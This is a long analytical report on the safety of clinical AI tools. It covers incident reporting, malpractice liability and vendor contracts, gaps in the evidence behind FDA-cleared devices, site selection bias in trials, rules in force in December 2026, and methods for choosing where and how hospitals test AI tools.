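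The main official source of incident records in the US is the Food and Drug Administration's system of adverse-event reports for medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, while individual doctors and patients report voluntarily.

Incident reporting works well for a pump that stops or a wire that breaks, but an AI tool can harm a patient without malfunctioning. A hospital that sets its sepsis model to catch 60% of cases has accepted that it will miss the other 40%, so staff may see no reason to report a miss. Many tools also fall outside the reporting system, including general chatbots and much of the software that writes visit notes. And because the reports don't include how often doctors used each device, no one can calculate an error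 rate from them.

ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, has collected reports of faulty medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 it added a way to report AI errors. Its reporting network is broader than the FDA's system in some ways, since it accepts near misses and errors by any AI tool used in care. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. But reporting is voluntary and confidential, so the reports are more useful for discovering new kinds of failure than for showing who suffers from them.

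ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or legal compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure, even though hospitals that employ such managers are probably better than average at noticing errors. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These percentages are shares of respondents, not patients.

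### Hospitals that check less also report less

A hospital can report an AI error only if someone notices it, connects it to the AI and takes the time to write it up. According to TechTarget, ECRI blames the under-reporting of harm in general on complicated reporting systems and on workplaces where staff don't feel safe raising concerns. AI adds another obstacle, because noticing an error often requires the same checking that would have prevented it. A doctor who compares an AI-written note with what the patient said will find and correct the mistakes and perhaps report them, but a doctor who signs the note unread won't notice them.

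The next table takes the three invented groups from the start of the report, each with 10,000 cases, and adds invented reporting rates.

| Group | Added errors | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: adopts and checks | 80 | 40% | 32 |
| B: adopts without checking | 320 | 5% | 16 |
| C: barely adopts | 40 | 5% | 2 |

Group B has more added errors than group A but files half as many reports. Anyone who ranked hospitals by reports would send help to group A, which needs it least. An increase in a hospital's reports can therefore be a good sign, at least for a while.

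The FDA may soon have better information, because ECRI (2026) announced in December that the agency had hired it to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help design the monitoring. If the monitoring covers every case at a hospital instead of relying on complaints, it could produce error rates. But the hospitals that volunteer may be those that already check their tools carefully, in which case the rates will understate errors at other hospitals.

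### When using AI is the legal risk, and when avoiding it is

Some of the cost of a medical error falls on whoever the law holds responsible. To win a malpractice case in the US, a patient usually has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care, and courts have traditionally judged this by what doctors customarily do. The legal risk of using AI therefore depends on how many other doctors use it.

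| | Few doctors use the tool | Most doctors use the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor departs from usual care on the AI's advice and harms the patient | High legal risk | Lower risk, if following such advice has become usual |
| A doctor doesn't use the AI and misses something it would have caught | Low legal risk | Possibly high risk |

While few doctors use AI, a cautious doctor is legally safest ignoring it, even when it would help the patient. Once most doctors use it, the same doctor may be safest using it, even when it isn't much good. The law could therefore slow the early part of Rogers's S-shaped adoption curve and speed up the later part. It also affects who can get compensation. A patient harmed by bad AI advice at an early-adopting hospital may have a good case, while one harmed by the lack of AI at another hospital probably has none, because the doctor there did what most doctors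 do.

Following custom isn't always a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, a US appeals court held the owner responsible for not having working radios, although few tugs carried them. In 1974 the Washington Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to ophthalmologists who hadn't given a young patient a cheap, harmless test for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people her age. A court might someday reason the same way about a failure to use an AI tool that is cheap, accurate and easy to use. But the glaucoma ruling was unusual, so a doctor who follows custom is still fairly safe.

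Some states also compare doctors with others in similar communities rather than with doctors nationwide. Under such a rule, a rural doctor could keep avoiding AI without legal risk long after city doctors had adopted it, if other rural doctors avoided it too. Patients in places with low adoption would then be the last to gain a legal claim when a doctor's failure to use AI harms them.

For lawyers, the rule about fake citations doesn't depend on custom. The Nebraska court repeated that lawyers must verify what they cite whether or not they use AI. Courts punish lawyers for failing to check, so this rule puts pressure on *m* without discouraging careful use of AI.

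### Contracts that pass the loss to the user

A hospital that has to compensate a patient may want the vendor that built the tool to contribute, but software contracts often prevent this. A vendor can disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, state that the clinician is responsible for every decision, and cap what it will pay at, for example, a year's fees. It may also require the hospital to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues.

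Suppose a wrong AI recommendation leads to a $2 million settlement, and the contract caps the vendor's share at one year's fees, or $100,000. The hospital or its insurer then pays at least $1.9 million, even if the fault was entirely in the software. A large health system might negotiate a higher cap or insist on seeing test results. A small independent hospital has less bargaining power and often no lawyer specialising in such contracts, so it will more often have to accept the standard terms. It is also less likely to have tested the tool, as the hospital surveys showed, so it may take on a larger risk without knowing its size.

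These terms also weaken the vendor's incentive to fix errors that only appear at certain hospitals. The vendor has the most control over *e*, but the hospital and its doctors pay when *e* is high. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a brief, published by the American Medical Association in November 2026, that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations. The association represents physicians, who would benefit from sharing the liability, but the proposal is sensible because a doctor can't repair a vendor's model.

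### How liability for unequal accuracy can backfire

Suppose an AI tool is less accurate for Black patients than for white patients, and the law makes doctors pay when they follow the tool's wrong advice for a Black patient. In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) use a mathematical model to show that doctors may respond by using the tool less for the patients the law is meant to protect.

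In the model, a doctor chooses between two treatments, one of which is right. The doctor has some confidence in the likelier one and can consult an AI before deciding. The AI is right with probability ρ, which is lower for the disadvantaged group. The doctor consults it for a disadvantaged patient only when the doctor's own confidence is below

ρ − (1 − ρ) × *wℓ*/*v* − (*c* − *wr*)/*v*.

Here *v* is the value of the right treatment to the patient, *c* is what using the AI costs the patient, *r* is what the doctor earns from using it, and *ℓ* is the expected liability for following wrong advice. The weight *w* measures how much doctors care about their own income and legal risk relative to the patient's health. For an advantaged patient, the middle term disappears because the liability doesn't apply.

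In the table's invented example, the AI is right for 90% of advantaged patients and 85% of disadvantaged ones, and the last term of the formula is 0.05. As in the model, every level of confidence from 50% to 100% is equally common.

| Patients | Liability (*wℓ*/*v*) | Doctor consults AI when less sure than | Share of patients for whom doctor uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | none | 85% | 70% |
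| Disadvantaged | 0 | 80% | 60% |
| Disadvantaged | 0.5 | 72.5% | 45% |
| Disadvantaged | 1 | 65% | 30% |

Lower accuracy alone creates a gap of 10 points, and moderate liability widens it to 25. The 15% of disadvantaged patients who lose access to the AI are those whose doctors are between 72.5% and 80% sure. These doctors choose correctly about 76% of the time, while the AI would have been right 85% of the time. About 130 more of every 10,000 disadvantaged patients therefore get the wrong treatment because the AI isn't used.

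This assumes the tool stays the same. In the full model, a company earns a fee each time a doctor uses the AI, and pays more to improve accuracy for the disadvantaged group because good data on that group are scarcer. Liability makes doctors more sensitive to errors in that group, so the company has a stronger reason to reduce those errors. If liability is high enough, the company makes the tool equally accurate for everyone, and the liability disappears. As liability rises, AI use for disadvantaged patients can therefore fall at first and then recover.

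The paper's warning applies mainly to weak tools and to the years before a better version arrives. The model's formulas imply that use for disadvantaged patients ends up below its no-liability level after the redesign only if the company would otherwise have sold a tool that was right for them less than 75% of the time. The tool in the example is right 85% of the time, so liability would reduce these patients' access only until the redesign.

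Luan and colleagues also find that a law requiring equal accuracy can harm both advantaged and disadvantaged patients. The company may meet it by making the tool much worse for advantaged patients and only slightly better for disadvantaged ones, and doctors who earn money from each use may then use it too often. If doctors instead lose something by using AI, such as reputation, the same requirement helps disadvantaged patients and harms only advantaged ones.

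Several assumptions limit how well the model applies to real hospitals. It leaves out ordinary malpractice liability, which applies to every patient. Doctors in the model choose when to consult the AI, and it follows that they always take its advice when they do, because consulting it would otherwise be a waste. The Kenyan officers, who got advice in every visit, fully followed fewer than a fifth of the serious alerts that reviewers examined. The model also assumes that doctors know how accurate the tool is for each group. Many hospitals haven't checked most of their AI models for bias, so their doctors couldn't adjust their use of a tool by group so precisely. They might avoid it for everyone, or not change how they use it at all. A doctor who withheld a useful tool from patients because of their race could also face a discrimination claim.

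The model is based on § 92.210, a US rule that the health department issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It bars providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of decision-support tools. Providers must make "reasonable efforts" to find out which of their tools use these traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule doesn't make them automatically liable for a tool's errors, and a difference in accuracy isn't necessarily unlawful.

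Luan and colleagues report that the rule was still in force in October 2026. But a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects without intent to discriminate, and accuracy gaps usually arise without such intent. Expected liability is therefore probably low currently. In the model, low liability deters doctors only slightly, but it also gives companies little reason to improve their tools for the patients they serve worst.

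## Where AI tools are tested now

If a tool works badly for some patients, the company can fix it only if someone tests it on those patients. Hospitals do some of this testing themselves, but small independent hospitals do the least, so they depend mostly on what companies and researchers have found elsewhere.

### What companies report about their tests

Companies generally need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell AI medical devices in the US, and the agency publishes a summary of the evidence for each one. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries for 691 devices cleared by July 2023, about three-quarters of which were for radiology.

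| Information | Devices whose summary gave it |
|---|---|
| Number of patients or cases studied | 47% |
| Number of study sites | 18% |
| Results by sex, age, race or another trait | 9% |
| Demographic make-up of the patients | 4.5% |
| Effects on patients, such as survival | 0.4% |

Among the 127 devices with a stated number of sites, the median was four. The median sample, where a summary gave one, was 300.

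A company that left this number out of its summary may still have tested its device at twenty hospitals. But a hospital that wants to know whether any of them resembled it would have to ask the company or look for a published study, and 61% of the devices had no supporting peer-reviewed research.

The clearance process helps explain the gaps. The 510(k) route, which 97% of the devices went through, requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It doesn't require independent clinical evidence for every new device, and about a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back to products without AI.

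The share of devices with reported results for different groups of patients rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19% afterwards, while the share with reported results from a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%. The share with peer-reviewed research also fell, though researchers have had less time to study the newer devices.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is a census of devices cleared through December 5, 2025. Eric Wu and colleagues published an earlier census of 130 devices in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. Companies had evaluated 126 of them only on past cases. Of the 41 devices with a known number of test sites, companies had tested 12 at one or two.

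### Whose patients are in the studies

Research on predictive AI comes mostly from a few countries. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review, lists 50 study locations, 26 of them in the US or China. None is in Africa, so the review includes no study from a setting comparable to a clinic like Penda's in Nairobi.

A 2020 review by Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, cited in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, found that the American patients used to train deep-learning algorithms came mostly from California, Massachusetts and New York. Of the 56 studies whose patients could be traced to a state, 40 used patients from at least one of those three, which together are home to about a fifth of Americans. Thirty-four states supplied no patients.

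Counting papers can also make the evidence look broader than it is. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* reviewed 20 publications that tested adult-trained imaging AI on children. Together they used only 16 sets of children's images, half of them from a single centre. Most of the rest were public collections, which any researcher can reuse.

Researchers testing language models have seldom used patients' records from anywhere. Suhana Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 studies of language models in health care in *JAMA* and found that 5% used real patient data. The studies date from 2022 to early 2024, so the share may well be higher now. Many of the other studies used exam questions, which include all the facts needed to answer them, while a real record may be incomplete or wrong, as some of the Nigerian health workers' notes were.

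### Twenty-six rural studies in fifteen years

Between 43 and 56 million Americans live in rural areas, depending on the definition. In *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, Brown and Davis (2025) looked for peer-reviewed studies that developed, introduced or evaluated AI in rural American health care. They screened 2,601 records from January 2010 to April 2025 and found 26 studies. Twelve were about databases and other research infrastructure, and 14 were about AI models.

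| Studies of AI models in rural US health care | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 14 |
| Reached the stage of putting a model into use | 4 |
| Ran a clinical trial | 2 |
| Tested a model on patients from a different place | 1 |
| Involved generative AI | 0 |

The two trials covered heart-disease risk and early signs of diabetes. Half of the 26 studies mentioned a lack of data or of people and tools to analyse it. The same shortages would stop a rural hospital from testing a tool it had bought.

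The review probably misses some rural patients, because it included only studies that described their setting as rural. Research since April 2025 has filled a little of the gap, such as Dutta and colleagues' sepsis study, which included two critical access hospitals. Still, most rural hospitals that use AI rely on evidence from places unlike them. Brown and Davis point out that a model can be accurate on average and still do badly for a group that its training data barely includes, such as people with exposures particular to rural life.

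### When sound studies give a wrong forecast

This matters more because the hospitals that host studies aren't typical. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, compared American hospitals that had hosted a clinical trial with those that never had. The trial hospitals were larger and more urban, had more advanced technology, and were in richer, better-educated counties. Fewer of their patients died after a heart attack or with pneumonia, but complications were more common, perhaps because these hospitals treat sicker people.

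A surgical example shows the danger of testing only at selected sites. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck, and accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. The trials were sound, but later research found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside them, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

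Allcott, an economist, calls this site selection bias. Let τ be the effect of a programme at one site, for people with given measured characteristics. A set of studies gives a fair forecast if

average τ at the sites studied = average τ at the sites not studied.

The two sides will be about equal if researchers choose many sites at random. If sites volunteer, or researchers pick convenient ones, adding more sites of the same kind won't close the gap.

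To measure the bias, Allcott needed many good trials of one programme, and used those run by Opower. The company worked with electricity suppliers to send households a letter that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households.

In the first ten trials, which covered 508,000 households, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used those results to predict the average saving at the next 101 sites, adjusting for differences between households in two ways.

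| | Saving at the 101 later sites |
|---|---|
| Forecast, after reweighting households to resemble those at later sites | 1.67% |
| Forecast, after adjusting with a regression | 1.92% |
| Actual result | 1.26% |

Nationally, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. Chance in the choice of sites can't explain them. The effect varied between sites with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically be off by about 0.45/√10, or 0.14 points, while the better forecast was off by 0.41 points.

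The regression made the forecast worse because it adjusted for electric heating but missed the differences that mattered. Later sites had more homes with electric heating, and such homes had saved more at the first ten sites, so the regression predicted larger savings. The important differences were harder to see in household data. Suppliers in environmentally minded areas signed up early, and their customers responded more. Many suppliers also sent the letters first to their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and only later to other customers. For-profit suppliers tended to join late and get weaker results. These decisions were all sensible, but together they made the early results overstate what later sites would save.

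Allcott found that randomised trials at other sites predicted a site's result better than a before-and-after comparison at the site itself. A hospital that wants to know whether AI reduces deaths may therefore learn more from a good trial elsewhere than from its own death rates. But the hospital can find out how often a tool is wrong without a comparison group, by checking the tool's output on cases where the hospital already knows the right answer.

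### Which way the bias runs for clinical AI

Letters about electricity are very different from sepsis alerts, so the size of the error won't be the same, but the mechanisms might be. Early clinical sites could differ from later ones on the four-quantity count in the following ways.

| Feature of early sites | Quantity it changes there | How early results mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff with time to check advice | Lower *m* | Too favourable |
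| Engineers who tune the tool to local patients | Lower *e* | Too favourable |
| Committed leaders who make sure staff act on good advice | Higher *b* | Too favourable |
| A first trial in the ward with the most to gain | Higher *b* | Too favourable |
| Few errors to begin with | Lower *b* | Not favourable enough |
| Very sick patients whose cases are hard to read | Higher *e* | Not favourable enough |

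One site can have both kinds of feature. Penda, for example, redesigned alerts that its officers ignored, but it also audited their work.

Suppose the biases happen to cancel out. The invented figures below are for 10,000 cases at each of two hospitals that use AI in every case.

| | Early hospital | Later hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Errors AI could prevent (*b*) | 5% | 8% |
| Harmful wrong advice (*e*) | 4% | 8% |
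| Wrong advice that staff miss (*m*) | 25% | 50% |
| Prevented errors | 500 | 800 |
| Added errors | 100 | 400 |
| Net benefit | 400 | 400 |

A trial at the early hospital that compared patients with and without AI would predict the net benefit at the later hospital exactly, but it would not show that AI harms four times as many patients there. A safety evaluation therefore needs more than a correct forecast of the average effect.

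No clinical AI tool has been through dozens of randomised trials, so nobody can yet repeat Allcott's test on one, and the direction of the overall bias is a matter of judgement. Early results on *e* and *m* seem more likely to be too good than too bad, because tuning and careful checking take staff that later hospitals often lack. Early results on *b* could be biased in either direction.

### What the rules require in December 2026

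The main American and European rules on medical AI do not require anyone to measure a tool's accuracy at each hospital that uses it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* attributes this gap in the US to the lack of a single body with authority over a tool from approval through everyday use.

| Rule | Who has to act | Closest it comes to local testing |
|---|---|---|
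| FDA device rules | Companies that sell devices | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, which can come from other hospitals |
| Federal certification of record systems | EHR vendors | Disclosure of any results on local data, until December 28 |
| § 92.210, on discrimination | Providers with federal funding | "Reasonable efforts" to find and reduce the risk of discrimination |
| Joint Commission guidance | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Advice to monitor tools in use |
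| EU AI Act | Hospitals and other users of high-risk AI | Monitoring in line with the supplier's instructions, not yet in force for medical devices |

The FDA doesn't review all medical AI. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if it works from ordinary medical information rather than images or signals, advises a health professional, and lets that professional review the basis for its advice. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its policy further for some software that gives a single recommendation. The exemption relies on the professional to catch mistakes, so it works least well where *m* is high.

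The certification rule mattered more because many tools inside record systems fall outside FDA review. Since January 2025, vendors of certified record systems have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including who funded it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls these disclosures the AI "model card". The card has fields for results from outside hospitals and for accuracy on local data, but a vendor can state that it has none. The rule therefore never required local testing, but it did let a hospital see when none had been done.

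A new rule called HTI-5 abolishes the card, along with vendors' duty to manage the risks of these tools. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors. ONC, the federal office behind the rule, first proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification requirements. The final rule drops 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but still removes the card.

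Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives ONC's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the discrimination rule. The first reason is true, but the cards' main readers are the hospital committees that choose and monitor tools, as some public comments pointed out. The last is weak because the FDA doesn't review many of these tools and the government has given low priority to cases of unintentional discrimination.

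Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts, which a large health system can probably do. Medicare, a customer no vendor can ignore, sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors in one of its pilots within three months. Small independent hospitals will probably lose the most from the end of the card because they have less bargaining power and do less testing of their own.

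The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool, and that hospitals monitor the tool once it is in use. The two organisations planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. Hospitals that already check their AI have the most reason to apply, so certification may do little for patients at other hospitals.

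Europe's AI Act puts more duties on the user. A hospital with a high-risk system must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works, report serious incidents and ensure that any input data the hospital controls suit the tool's purpose. The supplier must take account of the system's intended setting when it chooses training and test data. These duties could lead to local testing, but none requires an accuracy figure from each hospital. They were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. The high-risk list also covers tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but not the same tools when private lawyers use them.

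Local testing is routine for other medical products. Before an American hospital laboratory reports patients' results from most new commercial tests, federal rules require it to verify that the test is as accurate there as the manufacturer says. If the hospital then enters those results into a sepsis model, no federal rule requires it to check the accuracy of the model's score.

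## Choosing where to test

Nobody can afford to test every AI tool at every hospital, so someone has to choose which tests to pay for. Brian Anderson, the head of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), says in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* that one of the best-resourced hospitals in the US was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

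A test is useful only if its result could change what someone does. Testing is most useful where a tool affects many people, professionals are unlikely to catch its errors, and the error rate is very uncertain.

### What a test is worth

This example uses the same invented groups as before. Group A uses AI heavily and checks it, B uses it heavily without checking, and C barely uses it. Group A knows from its own tests that its tool gives harmful wrong advice in 3.5% to 4.5% of uses (*e*), while B and C know only that their rate is between 2% and 14%. The table shows what these ranges mean for every 10,000 cases.

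| Group | Added errors | Prevented errors | Net effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 to 90 | 400 | 310 to 330 fewer errors |
| B | 80 to 560 | 400 | From 320 fewer to 160 more |
| C, at its current low use | 10 to 70 | 50 | From 40 fewer to 20 more |
| C, if it used AI as much as B | 80 to 560 | 400 | From 320 fewer to 160 more |

No value in A's range would change the decision to use AI there. In B, a test could show whether *e* is below 10%, which determines whether AI does more good than harm. In C, AI can't do much harm while hardly anyone uses it, but the decision to use it more widely could go badly wrong.

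Suppose that every rate between 2% and 14% is equally likely. If B keeps using AI without testing it, AI prevents a net 80 errors per 10,000 cases on average. A perfect test would find a rate above 10% a third of the time, and B would then stop using the tool. At those rates the tool would have added a net 80 errors on average, so testing would prevent a third of 80, or about 27, more errors per 10,000 cases.

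The value of a test in C depends on what C would do without one.

| Situation | Net errors prevented without a test | With a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uses AI either way | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| B would carry on using AI | 80 | 107 | 27 |
| C would adopt AI widely anyway | 80 | 107 | 27 |
| C would stay at low use unless a test went well | 10 | 107 | 97 |
| C can't afford wider use, whatever the result | 10 | 13 | 3 |

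So a test could be worth most in the group that AI currently harms least. But about 70 of the 97 errors avoided come from adopting AI at all, and C could adopt AI without a test. If C can't afford a tool that passes, the test is worth almost nothing.

Money for an accuracy test is sometimes better spent on training staff to catch wrong advice. If B's staff learned to catch three-quarters of it, as A's do, B's added errors would fall by 160 on average, six times what the test is worth. AI would then do net good at any AI error rate below 20%, so no test result in B's range could change the decision to use it. This may be hard to achieve, since even physicians with 20 hours of AI training did much worse when the advice was flawed.

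These values are per 10,000 cases, so the number of errors a test prevents grows with a hospital's caseload, while the cost of the test grows much less. At B's rate, a test would prevent about 530 errors at a hospital with 200,000 cases and 13 at one with 5,000.

Real tests are also imperfect. By checking 400 cases, a hospital can usually estimate a rate near 8% to within about three percentage points, which is often enough to tell a good tool from a bad one. Rare conditions take longer to test. At the small Massachusetts hospitals in the sepsis study, 0.9% of visits involved sepsis, and one hospital would need about 11 months to see 100 cases. Somebody also has to decide which answers were right, and in the Nigerian study, physicians who had met the patients often disagreed with those who had only read the notes.

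### Sites that can stand in for others

A test at a small hospital is far more useful if the result also applies to forty hospitals like it. Economists and education researchers have developed several ways to choose sites whose results apply elsewhere.

Purposive sampling means choosing sites deliberately rather than at random. It has a poor reputation because researchers often choose whichever sites are willing. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) treats it as another name for convenience sampling, which can produce the kind of bias that Allcott measured. One remedy is stratified random sampling, in which researchers divide the hospitals into types, such as rural hospitals that don't use Epic, and draw some at random from each type.

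Hospitals picked by lottery can still refuse to take part, and a rural hospital with two IT staff has good reason to. A project described by the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US education department, compared ways to replace sites that refuse. With only one or two tests, a lottery can also pick a very unusual hospital.

Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, choose sites deliberately but by a strict rule. They borrow a method for placing facilities, such as warehouses, close to the clients they serve. For hospitals, it would work as follows. For each pair of hospitals, someone estimates *C*, the most that the tool's effect could plausibly differ between them. The method then picks up to *k* test sites so as to minimise

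sum over all hospitals of *w* × (*C* between that hospital and its nearest test site),

where *w* is the weight each hospital gets. Each untested hospital relies on the result from the nearest test site and ignores the others. This may seem wasteful, since an average of several sites is less vulnerable to chance. But the average also includes results from hospitals that are less similar, and Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that this does more damage in the worst case when sites may differ a lot. When sites differ little, it is better to pool the results.

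In the invented example below, each of five hospitals has a position on a scale. The tool's net benefit could differ between two hospitals by as much as the gap between their positions. The last two columns show how far off a forecast could be, in errors per 10,000 cases, if the tool were tested only at the hospital in that row.

| Test site | Patients | Position | Average over hospitals | Average over patients |
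|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospital | 50,000 | 0 | 160 | 58 |
| City hospital | 20,000 | 60 | 124 | 68 |
| Town hospital | 5,000 | 200 | 96 | 159 |
| Rural hospital | 5,000 | 240 | 104 | 189 |
| Remote hospital | 5,000 | 300 | 140 | 242 |

The best site for a single test is the town hospital if every hospital counts equally, but the teaching hospital, where a lot of testing already happens, if every patient does. Counting patients equally can therefore leave rural patients with the least reliable forecast, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. A second test largely removes the conflict. Testing at both the teaching hospital and the rural hospital lowers the average possible error to 32 over hospitals and 20 over patients, and no other pair does better on either measure.

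Montiel Olea and colleagues applied the method to a programme in Bangladesh that taught families to receive money by phone from relatives working in the city. The original trial covered one migration route. The method compared 41 routes on 13 characteristics, such as distance and household income, and picked a different route, which was more typical on most of those characteristics. There are 1.1 billion ways to choose ten of the 41 routes, but standard software found the best combination in under a second.

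Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, studied the same programme across hundreds of routes in South Asia. They used the original trial to predict the effect on each route and estimate how uncertain that prediction was, then looked for the test sites most likely to improve decisions everywhere. A test at one randomly chosen site could be almost useless. Testing where they expected the largest effects, and assuming other places would do as well, could leave people worse off than not testing. The most useful sites were fairly typical ones where it was unclear beforehand whether the programme would suit people.

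These comparisons rely on the researchers' own model of how effects vary, so their method was bound to do well. The methods also give different results. When Montiel Olea and colleagues scored Gechter and colleagues' preferred pair of Bangladeshi routes by the k-median rule, it ranked 455th of 820. Still, both methods imply that it is a mistake to test only where success is most likely, which is where a vendor would naturally look for its first customers.

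*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a third approach. Researchers specify in advance how later sites might differ, then choose test sites that protect against the worst case of that difference. For clinical AI, the obvious worry is that later hospitals will have fewer staff to check the AI's advice.

All these methods depend on knowing which differences between hospitals matter. Allcott's forecasts of electricity savings got worse after he adjusted for the wrong difference between sites. Hospital surveys cover size, location and medical-records vendor, but not how much time a nurse has to question an alert, which may matter more.

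### Who should run the tests

A developer can test a tool once for all its customers and fix the problems it finds. But Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, point out that developers tend to test what they advertise. A company that makes billing software will want to show that it raises revenue, and may never check how the software affects patients. They also warn that the cost of evaluation can push researchers towards convenient settings such as academic hospitals. Their report came out of a meeting convened by the medical journal *JAMA* that included people from Epic, Google and Microsoft as well as hospitals and universities.

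Independent laboratories would remove the developer's conflict of interest. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024) proposed a partnership between government and industry that would test models and share reports on their performance across different populations and sites. CHAI planned for the labs to evaluate models before, during and after deployment. Anderson promoted a network of roughly 30 labs spread across the country's regions and populations.

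The plan collapsed in early 2025. When about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in October 2024, they were still asking who would pay and how poorly funded hospitals would get access to the results. Republican members of Congress argued that the labs would lead to "regulatory capture and stifle innovation", according to Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. Critics feared that companies involved in CHAI, such as Google and Microsoft, would control their smaller competitors' access to the market. In October 2025 two senior health officials wrote that the government wouldn't make taxpayers fund the labs.

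Anderson now calls the idea a misstep and gives a different reason. He says hospitals turned out to want help monitoring the tools they already had more than help testing new ones before buying them. That may be true of large hospitals with dozens of tools, but hospitals in group C have hardly any to monitor, and their main decision is whether to buy one.

The fear of capture is a good reason to keep large vendors from running the labs, but not a reason to reject independent testing in general. The proposal listed alternatives, including government, commercial and local labs, and suggested starting with a few, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2024). Some smaller efforts have survived. The American Heart Association is working on a lab for predictive AI in heart disease, and the company BeeKeeper AI has arranged to test heart-failure models on records from two medical schools.

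Testing a tool on stored records in a laboratory can narrow the range of *e* without putting patients at risk, but it can't measure how often busy staff catch the tool's errors (*m*) or how many of their own errors the tool prevents (*b*). If the records come only from academic hospitals, the estimate of *e* may not hold elsewhere.

### Testing at every hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, want each hospital to test a model before using it and to repeat the test regularly. The hospital would first run the model on past records. It would then run the model on current patients in "silent mode", with the predictions hidden from doctors, and compare the predictions with what happened. Even a small amount of local data can help adapt the model. Nigam Shah of Stanford co-wrote both the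 letter and the proposal for national laboratories, so the two ideas don't necessarily conflict.

The letter's best argument concerns models that predict both how a hospital works and how a disease develops. A patient's chance of readmission depends partly on local routines, so it would be suspicious if one model predicted it equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) add in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurements change over time, so a good result at one hospital can stop holding even there.

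*From bedside to bench* maintains that tests done elsewhere remain essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it, because they show whether its predictions hold up under different conditions. A hospital choosing between five products can't run all five in silent mode, so it needs results from elsewhere to narrow the choice.

Perhaps few hospitals can do local testing properly. According to Angus and colleagues, Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, doubts that any American health system can validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. But most hospitals with predictive AI reported in the national survey that they had checked most of their models for accuracy. Both could be right if Califf means rigorously testing whether patients do better, while the hospitals mean comparing predictions with outcomes. The simpler check is still useful because it estimates *e*.

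### Would a testing requirement shut out poorer hospitals?

The strongest objection to mandatory local testing is that hospitals without the staff to do it would have to go without AI. Gulamali and colleagues call mandatory testing a "compliance-first" approach and predict that it would widen the gap between rich and poor hospitals. They think governments should help poorer hospitals test before requiring it.

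The earlier figures suggest when the objection succeeds. Suppose hospitals like those in group B must either test their tool or stop using it. Those that test would prevent a net average of 107 errors per 10,000 cases, while those that can't would have to stop using the tool and so prevent none. Without the rule, the hospitals would prevent a net average of 80. The rule therefore does net good only if more than about three-quarters of them can comply (80/107).

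| What hospitals know about *e* | Average net errors prevented without testing | Share that must be able to comply for the rule to help |
|---|---|---|
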